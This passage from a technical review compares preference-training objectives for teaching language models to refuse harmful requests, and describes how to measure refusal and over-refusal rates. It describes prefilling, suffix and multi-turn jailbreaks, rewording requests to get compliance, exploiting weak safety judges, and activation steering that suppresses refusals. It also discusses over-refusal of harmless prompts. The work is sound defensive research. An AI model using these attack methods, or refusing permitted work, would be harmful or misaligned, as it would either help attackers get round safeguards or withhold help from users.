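The inner product $s_w \cdot s_l$ is usually positive, because the two answers depend on many of the same parameters. Pushing the rejected answer down therefore drags the chosen one down too, and pushing the chosen answer up lifts the rejected one. With $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the chosen answer avoids losing probability and the rejected one avoids gaining it only if

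$$\rho\, \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

Chen and colleagues name this range the disentanglement band. Below it both answers lose probability, and above it both gain.

In DPO the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is always 1, so the chosen answer loses probability whenever $s_w \cdot s_l$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$. Razin and colleagues' CHES score uses hidden embeddings to estimate the difference $s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2$. Filtering by CHES removes the pairs for which a ratio of 1 is too low, whereas a new objective can change the ratio.

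The condition describes one small step on one pair. In practice, the other pairs in a batch also shift the probabilities of both answers, and the gradients change as training proceeds.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest change adds an SFT term for the chosen answer:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \ln \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

This increases $d_w$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $d_l$ alone. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) uses such a term and drops the reference model.

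Suppose a refusal has a gradient of length 1, a longer harmful completion has a gradient of length 4, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The band then runs from 2 to 8. The table uses these invented numbers, with beta and $\lambda$ both set to 0.1. "Later" is the point where $1-\sigma(u)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Ratio | Change in refusal | Change in harmful completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
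| DPO, start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| With likelihood term, start | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| With likelihood term, later | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

The added term makes the refusal's probability rise instead of fall. But the term's strength stays constant while the DPO weight shrinks, and once $1-\sigma(u)$ drops below one seventh, the harmful completion also becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in CPO, which often reached or exceeded the top of the band, making both answers more likely.

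The term raises the probability of the exact wording of the chosen answer and, through shared parameters, of similar answers. It works best when the developer wants to see that wording often. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding the term to the loss raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

SimPO replaces each log probability with its average per token, so its ratio is the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen one's. If the chosen answer is a 10-token refusal and the rejected one is a 200-token harmful completion, the ratio is 20. DIL-BCE gives each answer its own loss, so $d_w$ rises if the chosen answer loses probability and $d_l$ falls as the rejected one does. Its ratio starts at 1, like DPO's, but in the experiments by Chen and colleagues it generally moved into the band and stayed there.

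They also propose reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes in any objective so that their ratio is $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example this would be 4. They estimate the lengths from the gradients of the output layer alone, so the method takes little compute.

Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with and without calibration. With DPO, calibration raised the average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's gain was large because its uncalibrated DPO run had failed. That model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would achieve, while most other objectives gave about 61%. Calibration made little difference to runs that had trained well without it. The benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show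 whether calibration makes refusals more reliable.

### Limiting the downward push

A developer can also reach the band by weakening $d_l$. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, do this to prevent the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer concentrates probability on the most likely one. Their loss, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's term by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

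$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - g \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. When $s = 0.5$, the gate is almost exactly 1 and the loss behaves like DPO. When $s = 0.05$, the gate is 0.08, so the downward push on the rejected answer is only 8% as strong as the upward push on the chosen one. The gate also slows the growth of the expression in square brackets, which keeps $1-\sigma(u)$ higher and prolongs the upward push on the chosen answer.

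Mouiche and Bahi compared several objectives on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes in log probability since SFT.

| Objective | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

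IPO sets a fixed target for the change in margin, so it stops widening the margin once it reaches that target. Cal-DPO adds a target for the change in each answer's log probability. Much of the improvement over DPO may come from stopping earlier, since the three best objectives all ended with much smaller margins. But Gate-DPO preserved the chosen and unrelated answers better than IPO did at the same margin. SFT on both answers slowed the decline in Ren and Sutherland's experiments but did not protect the chosen answers here.

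Mouiche and Bahi found similar benefits in other models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges generally preferred the gated models' answers. These results concern probabilities and general answer quality.

In refusal training, the gate can stay open even when the model almost never starts the harmful completion. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the completion's first token to one in a million, while the other 199 tokens still have a probability of 0.5 each. The geometric mean of the 200 probabilities is 0.47, so the gate stays open and training keeps lowering the completion's probability. A second version of the gate, based on the lowest tenth of the token probabilities, has the same problem.

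### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which the DPO loss follows. They replace the KL divergence with

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left( \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \ln t$. For the derivation to give a usable loss, the slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. To resist displacement, $f$ must also have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. The KL function has its minimum at $t = 0.37$, which is why the limit is 37% under the restricted penalty, which covers only the answers in the data.

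SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\ln t)^2/2$, which meets both conditions. With $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference model, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta\, \frac{\ln t_w}{t_w} - \beta\, \frac{\ln t_l}{t_l} \right)$$

DPO has the same formula without the two denominators. Dividing by $t$ penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability much more heavily. If that probability drops to a tenth of the reference value, the answer's term is −23 times beta, compared with −2.3 times beta in DPO.

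The denominators also limit how far training needs to move the probability of either answer. The chosen answer's term peaks when its probability has grown by a factor of $e$, or 2.7, and beyond that the loss pushes it back down. Training can therefore directly raise a refusal that starts at 0.10 only to about 0.27, and any further increase in the refusal rate must come from refusals worded differently. At a beta of 0.01, reducing the rejected answer to 1% of its reference probability brings the loss down to 0.01. DPO would need the margin to grow by 460 to reach the same loss.

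The second condition is necessary but not sufficient. Pipano and colleagues prove that any function that reaches its minimum below 1 forces displacement under the same conditions as KL does. If the minimum is at exactly 1, their theorem shows that the answers in the data still can't rise above their reference probabilities, but it doesn't rule out a fall below them.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reportedly caused less displacement than DPO, with competitive quality. This experiment doesn't show how SquaredPO affects responses to harmful requests.

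### Separating safety from helpfulness

All the objectives described so far treat a refusal like any other chosen answer. Preference data can also include a separate safety label, which matters when the more helpful answer is the harmful one.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to predict a reward for helpfulness and another to predict a cost for harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, state its objective as maximising the average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to the constraint

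$$c(x,y) \le 0$$

where $c$ is the cost of an answer that the model gives. In practice, training maximises $r - \mu c$ and raises the multiplier $\mu$ when the answers are too costly.

In an invented example, a harmful completion has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. At $\mu = 1$ the two score equally. At $\mu = 3$ the refusal leads by 4, and with a beta of 0.5 and starting refusal-to-harm odds of 0.125, the ideal odds become 373. Safe RLHF thus controls harm separately from helpfulness, but it needs two extra models and reinforcement learning.

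SafeDPO avoids both. After using the safety labels to repair the data, it trains on each pair of a safe and an unsafe answer with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma(u - \Delta)$$

The offset $\Delta$ requires a larger change in the margin before the loss becomes small. With a beta of 0.1 and an offset of 5, for example, the weight $1-\sigma(u-\Delta)$ starts at 0.99 instead of 0.5 and reaches 0.5 only when the margin has grown by 50. The upward and downward pushes remain equal, so the offset does nothing to prevent displacement. This fits Cherednichenko and Klypa's finding that the chosen answers lost a lot of probability under SafeDPO, as they did under DPO.

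Nguyen and colleagues derive SafeDPO's offset from a reward of $r - C$ for unsafe answers and $r$ for safe ones, with $C$ in the role of $\Delta$. Their own method, Bregman safety optimisation (BSO), generalises the loss. The version they use gives each pair a weight proportional to

$$R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}, \qquad R = e^{C-u}$$

when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one unsafe. For two safe answers, $C$ drops out of the formula. SafeDPO's weight can't exceed a fixed limit, whereas this one grows with $R$, so training concentrates on the pairs that teach safety. Both answers in a pair still receive equal pushes.

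Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared BSO with SFT, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety second. The three existing safety methods produced fewer harmful answers than SFT but were less helpful, while BSO improved on both measures.

BSO is sensitive to its settings. On the Qwen model, a penalty $C$ of 30 and a $\lambda$ of 0.2 worked best, and with these values BSO was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO. Harmlessness dropped at penalties of 40 or more, and both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed when $\lambda$ reached 0.6. Taken literally, the formula with the best settings initially gives a safe-unsafe pair about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the weight of a pair of two safe answers. Another limitation is that the models that judged helpfulness and harm come from the same project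 as the training data.

### Holding each answer near its reference

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan by choosing the pushes first and then finding a loss that produces them. With $m$ for the margin itself, not its change since the start of training, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(m + \tau) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \ln \cosh\!\left( \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

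The first term pushes hardest on pairs the model ranks wrongly and has almost no effect on those it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The second term pulls each answer back towards its reference probability. If both answers lose probability, this pull strengthens the upward push on the chosen answer and weakens the downward push on the rejected one, which raises the ratio $d_w/d_l$. The pull has a maximum strength, so it can't overwhelm the first term as a quadratic penalty might.

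Using the margin itself creates a problem for bare refusals. Suppose a model starts a 10-token refusal with a probability of one in a million, and every other token in the refusal and in a 200-token harmful completion has a probability of 0.5. The log probability is about −20 for the refusal and −139 for the harmful completion, so the margin already favours the refusal by 119 because it is shorter. With the recommended $\tau$ of 1, the weight on this pair is about 10⁻⁵², so the pair would have almost no effect on training even though the model almost never refuses. As written, the loss is better suited to safety advice that is about as long as the harmful completion.

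Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on their eight base models, using four sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones that look risky. IPO kept over-refusal low but made the models only slightly safer. SafeDPO, like DPO, made them much safer but increased over-refusal and lowered quality. Suan made them nearly as safe as DPO did, without these drawbacks.

Raising beta also moved Llama-3.1-8B steadily closer to the reference model under Suan, while DPO and SafeDPO showed no such regular pattern. At a beta of 0.01, DPO damaged the model's answers so badly that the rate of harmful answers became meaningless. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings for these tests and used published default settings for the other methods, which probably favours Suan.

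Two outside groups (Nguyen and colleagues; Cherednichenko and Klypa) have now compared SafeDPO with other methods. Both found that it improved safety and reduced helpfulness, although both were promoting a competing method.

### Joining refusal training to unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, separate the two pushes completely. Their loss, DOOR, adds an SFT term for a safe answer $y_s$ to an unlearning term for a harmful answer $y_h$:

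$$-\ln \pi(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \ln \sigma\!\left( -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} \right)$$

In the first term, $y_{h,<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point. The model therefore learns to refuse even after it has started to comply, which it doesn't learn from DPO's pairs.

The second term lowers the harmful answer's probability. Its gradient weight starts at 1 and shrinks as that answer becomes less likely. At a beta of 0.5, the weight is 0.18 when the probability has fallen to 1% of its reference value. The term that raises the safe answer's probability keeps its full weight however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to safe tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening.

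Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful prompts from two benchmarks. They generated the harmful answers with a copy of the model that they had deliberately made unsafe. To preserve general ability, they also added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmless prompts and gave it 80% of the total weight.

The table gives the Llama results. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In a suffix attack, the attacker ends the prompt with a string that a search algorithm has found to weaken refusals. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker leads the conversation towards the harmful request step by step. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

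| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling success | Suffix success | Multi-turn success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Training the model to refuse after a harmful opening provides most of the protection against prefilling attacks. The unlearning term helps more against suffix attacks, and no version protects much against multi-turn attacks. DOOR barely changed the refusal rate on XSTest, whereas DPO and W-DOOR raised it.

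Llama lost little general ability. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 57.7% to 56.5% with DOOR and 56.4% with DPO. Gemma's score fell further, from 53.6% to 50.4% with DOOR and 47.8% with DPO.

Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO made the safe tokens after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model, while the SFT-based methods made them much more likely. The decrease under DPO is likelihood displacement, and it occurs in the contexts that a prefilling attack exploits.

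### Training on fresh samples

With a fixed dataset, only the answers in the pairs receive a direct push. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one receives a push that depends on its reward. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average update is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the model's current average reward. Any answer can receive a push, but only if the model writes it.

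The earlier invented example with four response classes shows the difference. Its average reward is −0.64. If each class is a single token with its own logit, the push on that logit is the class's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

| Response class | Probability | Reward | Push on the logit | Push from a DPO pair of refusal and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | +0.164 | Up |
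| Safety advice | 0.05 | 1.2 | +0.092 | None |
| Harmful completion | 0.80 | −1 | −0.288 | Down |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | +0.032 | None |

If reinforcement learning shifts probability to an unexpected kind of answer, the model starts to write such answers, and the reward model scores them. A model that puts 0.978 of its probability on answers outside the preference pair can have a good DPO loss, but reinforcement learning would score those answers in almost every sample. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that developers also estimate the KL penalty from the sampled answers, so it restrains whatever the model currently writes.

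The downward push on harmful completions also fades as they become rarer. When they have a probability of 0.001, a batch of 64 answers has only a 6% chance of containing one. Training therefore rarely pushes down answers that are already very unlikely, which is when squeezing is strongest.

Training on the model's own samples also limits what it can learn. If the model writes safety advice once in 10,000 answers, a thousand samples have only about a 10% chance of including any, and training can't reward advice that never appears. Such training also gives the model little of the practice that DOOR provides in recovering from harmful openings.

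There is little direct evidence on whether fresh samples improve refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues found that Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both made models safer but less helpful, though they tested only models with at most 3 billion parameters. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave a comparison with reinforcement learning to future work.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate method, DPO on pairs of answers sampled from the model being trained. For each prompt, they chose the safe answer with the highest reward and rejected the unsafe answer with the lowest. If all the samples were safe, they rejected the safe answer with the lowest reward.

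A Llama 3 model gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time after SFT. DPO on safety data alone raised this to 90.4%, but judges rated the new model's answers more helpful than the SFT model's in only 35.9% of comparisons. With 16 samples per prompt and a mixture of safety and helpfulness prompts, 99.5% of answers were harmless and the helpfulness win rate was 54.4%. Training on the two kinds of prompt one after the other gave 99.8% and 39.6%, so mixing them mattered a great deal for helpfulness.

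Increasing the samples to 64 left the mixed results almost unchanged, at 99.4% and 54.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts limit the results, because few answers to a purely harmful request can be both safe and helpful. Over 30% of their sampled answers to such prompts received the lowest helpfulness score. Unlike reinforcement learning, sampling before DPO produces pairs that can't reflect any shift in probability during training.

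### The objectives compared

In the table, "own tests" means that the method's developers ran the comparison, and no outside repetition is known.

| Objective | What it fixes | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | Adds a constant upward push on the chosen answer | Can raise the rejected answer too | Razin and colleagues found filtering more effective for refusals; Chen and colleagues saw both answers rise under CPO |
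| Reward calibration | Balance between the two pushes | Extra gradient estimates | Own tests on general benchmarks; large gains mainly in failed runs |
| Gate-DPO | Weakens the push on unlikely rejected answers | Smaller margin; the gate misses a change confined to the opening | Own tests of probabilities and answer quality, up to 7 billion parameters |
| SquaredPO | Makes a fall in the chosen answer costly | Limits the chosen answer's direct gain | Own tests on summaries |
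| Safe RLHF | Limits harm separately from helpfulness | Two extra models and reinforcement learning; some helpfulness | Nguyen and colleagues repeated it on two small models |
| SafeDPO | Puts the safe answer first and demands a wider margin | Displacement, over-refusal and lower quality | Two outside groups found better safety and lower helpfulness |
| BSO | Gives more weight to pairs that teach safety | Sensitive settings | Own tests on two small models |
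| Suan | Holds both answers near their reference probabilities | Nearly ignores pairs with a much shorter refusal | Own tests on eight base models, with tuned settings for Suan only |
| DOOR | Pushes each answer independently and trains refusal after harmful openings | Some general ability; little protection in multi-turn attacks | Own tests on two models, with several kinds of attack |
| Reinforcement learning on fresh samples | Scores whatever the model currently writes | Repeated sampling and a reliable reward; can't reinforce answers that never appear | Safe RLHF is the only direct test here, on models of up to 3 billion parameters |

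## Measuring how far the probabilities moved

The loss on preference pairs can fall while a model becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests. To find out how training changed the model's responses, a developer has to sample answers before and after training, under identical conditions, and count how many fall into each response class.

### Fixing the conditions

The comparison needs harmful prompts, plainly harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look risky. Chen and colleagues used these three groups in their study of over-refusal. None of the prompts should appear in the training data. A prompt's wording matters as much as its subject. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied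 every time with 263 of the rewritten requests.

The next setting is the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards tokens that are already likely. Suppose the first token opens a refusal with a probability of 0.90 and a compliant answer with 0.10 (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the compliant opening falls to 0.04. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy sampling), so the compliant opening never appears. Class masses should therefore be estimated from samples drawn at a temperature of 1, even if users will get a lower one. The length limit should also be high enough for answers to finish, because some begin as refusals and turn harmful later.

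The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, can have a large effect. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested several system prompts on 36 biology prompts. The results varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies.

Earlier turns in the conversation also affect compliance. Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 for one-line negative opinions about institutions. The model complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly, 10.8% after answering a harmless factual question, and 65.8% after refusing a larger version of the same request.

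Refusals are harder to interpret when a model runs behind a commercial service, because the provider may also run a separate filter. Weidener and colleagues found the same reason code on 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, and they attribute this more to the service than to the models' weights. Jordan logged blocks by the filter separately. A developer measuring the effect of preference training should do the same, or test the model without the filter.

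The number of answers to sample per prompt depends on how much the answers vary. Jordan drew four new answers for each of about 4,500 pairs of a model and a prompt it had refused once. Only 399 pairs went on to the next experiment as clear mixtures, with at least one refusal and at least one other answer. When a model responds to most prompts in nearly the same way every time, adding prompts gives more information than drawing more answers to each one.

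Suppose a developer samples 10 answers to each of 200 prompts and half of the 2,000 answers are refusals. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the refusal rate would be 1.1 percentage points. In the extreme case where the model always refused half the prompts and never refused the others, the standard error would be 3.5 points, the same as with one answer per prompt.

A sound analysis therefore treats the prompt as the unit. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the refusal rate before training from the rate after it, then averages these differences. To get a 95% confidence interval, a program draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages. Jordan used this method with 60 requests and 10,000 draws.

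### Four masses on two kinds of prompt

The results of such a test might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and the harmless prompts are ones that look risky.

| Response class | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Safety advice | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
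| Harmful completion | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Training has cut the probability of harmful completions from 0.52 to 0.05, and most of that probability has gone to safety advice. The refusal rate, the most common measure in published work, could show either an improvement or a decline, depending on what the judge counts as a refusal. On harmful prompts, the rate falls from 30% to 20% if the judge counts only bare refusals, but rises from 45% to 85% if it also counts safety advice.

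The refusal rate also doesn't show what the other answers contain. In the table, "other" has more than tripled on harmful prompts. The extra answers could be harmless remarks or repetitive nonsense, so somebody has to read a sample.

On harmless prompts, an ordinary helpful answer counts as "other", because there is no harmful content to supply. The model withheld what the user wanted in 6% of answers before training and in 18% afterwards. Most of this increase in over-refusal came from warnings and redirections, so a test that counted only bare refusals would show a rise from 4% to just 6%.

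### Log probabilities and margins

The log probability of a fixed answer can be calculated exactly in one forward pass, which is faster than sampling answers and doesn't require a judge to classify them. This makes it useful for monitoring every few steps of training. The per-token KL divergence can also show where in the answer the predictions changed.

But a fixed answer is only one wording among thousands. In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, the log probability of the chosen answers fell whether refusals became rarer or more common. Tracking several rewordings of each answer, as Ren and Sutherland did, reduces this problem but still misses answers that nobody thought to include.

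The margin has the same weakness, and it can also grow while both answers lose probability. A short refusal can have a positive margin over a long completion even if the model rarely refuses, so the margin's sign is hard to interpret, and the change in the margin is more informative than its level.

For harmless prompts, Chen and colleagues measure the log probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful answer. If this difference rises during safety training, the refusal has become more likely relative to that particular answer, which is an early warning of over-refusal. Confirming over-refusal still requires sampling the model's answers.

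### The probability of refusal openings

Summing the probabilities of many refusal openings covers more wordings without sampling responses. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 22 such openings by hand and summed their probabilities for each of 48 harmful cybersecurity requests. They did this for five models that can write code, before and after SFT on 300 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers.

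In the original models, the average summed probability was between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model. After the harmful training, it was between 0.03 and 0.07. Tian and colleagues then repeated the training with a defence that keeps the model's first-token predictions near their original values and trains the model on a complete refusal. With this defence, the sum was between 0.34 and 0.77.

A list of openings whose probabilities will be added can't include one that extends another. In the diary example, "I can't" had a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and "I can't help" had 0.06. Every answer that starts with "I can't help" also starts with "I can't", so adding the two would count the same 0.06 twice.

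The measure leaves out refusals whose openings aren't on the list. Safety advice often opens with the subject of the request, as in "Reading it in secret could cost you her trust". A model trained to give such advice could therefore put less probability on the listed openings while becoming safer.

The results of Tian and colleagues contain a mismatch of this kind. The defended models had a lower opening probability than the originals, yet they gave harmful answers to 23% of requests on three harmful-code benchmarks, compared with 52% for the originals. The two measurements used different prompts, which may explain part of the mismatch.

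A model that is very likely to start its answer with a refusal can still go on to provide harmful content, which can be detected only by checking the complete answer. Tian and colleagues sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely one fine-tuned model was to start its answer with a refusal. Where that probability was at least 0.9, 22 of 32 answers went on to provide harmful content. Where it was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 of 68 did. This model had just been trained on harmful completions, so the figures don't apply to an ordinary safety-trained model, whose refusals usually continue as refusals.

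### How automatic judges err

Researchers can rarely read thousands of answers, so they use software to sort them. The oldest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. It therefore miscounts nonsense and safety advice that lack these phrases as successful attacks, and it treats a harmful completion that begins with an apology as a refusal.

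*PandaGuard* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that a phrase-matching judge reported much higher attack success than three language-model judges did. Cohen's kappa between the phrase matcher and the language models was only 0.071 to 0.126, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If training replaces bare refusals with safety advice, phrase matching could report higher attack success even though the model has become safer.

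Language models make better judges, but their errors depend on style and subject. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24, meaning that the judge missed up to 24 more of every 100 harmful answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are good at spotting explicit harm such as violence but generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

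*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a new jailbreak may have a higher measured success rate only because it is better at exploiting the judge. Preference training carries a similar risk when the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the final model, because training favours answers the judge mislabels.

If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the overall count. Let $\theta$ be the true refusal rate. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of refusals it recognises, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of other answers it correctly leaves unflagged. The expected share of answers that it labels as refusals is

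$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge labels 90% of answers as refusals, and that it catches 95% of true refusals but wrongly flags 10% of other answers. The estimated true refusal rate is (0.90 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. This judge's raw rate is too low when the true rate is above two thirds and too high when it is below, so a true rate of 20% would appear as 27%.

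The error rates are also estimates, based on answers that people have labelled by hand. If the 90% comes from 1,000 independent answers and the error rates come from 100 refusals and 100 other answers labelled by hand, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 100%. Most of that width comes from the small hand-labelled set, so sampling another 10,000 answers would barely narrow it.

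A before-and-after comparison needs the judge's error rates measured separately for each model. In an invented example, training raises the true refusal rate from 60% to 70% but replaces stock refusals with safety advice, so the share of refusals the judge detects drops from 95% to 80%. If the judge also mislabels 10% of other answers as refusals in both cases, the measured refusal rate falls from 61% to 59%, even though the true rate rose.

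| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 60% | 70% |
| Share the judge labels as refusals | 61% | 59% |
| Corrected with the error rates from before training | 60% | 58% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 70% |

Using the same judge error rates to correct both models' scores can turn a rise of 10 points into a fall of 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data, with judges marking exam answers from two models as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for the other's. For a judge that guesses, the sum would be 1. The correction divides by the amount above 1, so mistakes in the error rates matter most when the judge is weak.

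A developer should therefore label some answers from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. Using two judges also helps. Jordan required two judges from other companies' model families to agree before counting an answer as compliant, and then labelled 100 answers blind. These labels matched 91% of the judges' joint verdicts.

### Harmful answers too rare to see

When a test finds no harmful completions, the true rate can still be above zero. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

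$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 330 samples is harmful, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful completion is 0.9%, or about 1 in 110. At the 0.13% probability in the earlier four-class example, 330 samples would include no harmful completions about two times in three. The chance of seeing at least one is 72% with 1,000 samples, and reaching 95% would take nearly 2,400.

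The limit holds only if the answers are independent. Ten answers to each of 33 prompts aren't equivalent to one answer to each of 330, because a harmful answer may be likely only for a kind of prompt that the 33 don't include. The limit also applies only to the average over prompts like those tested, so the rate for any single prompt could be much higher.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, they took one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

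| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score on greedy answers but differ by 10 points after repeated sampling. Some of the increase may come from judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would have at least one flagged. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest the judge flags their safe answers less often than that, but its error rate could differ between models. When harmful answers are this rare, somebody has to check the flagged ones by hand.

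Sampling 10,000 answers for every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. This version, $q$, writes the answers, and each harmful one counts only as much as the original model, $\pi$, would have been likely to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

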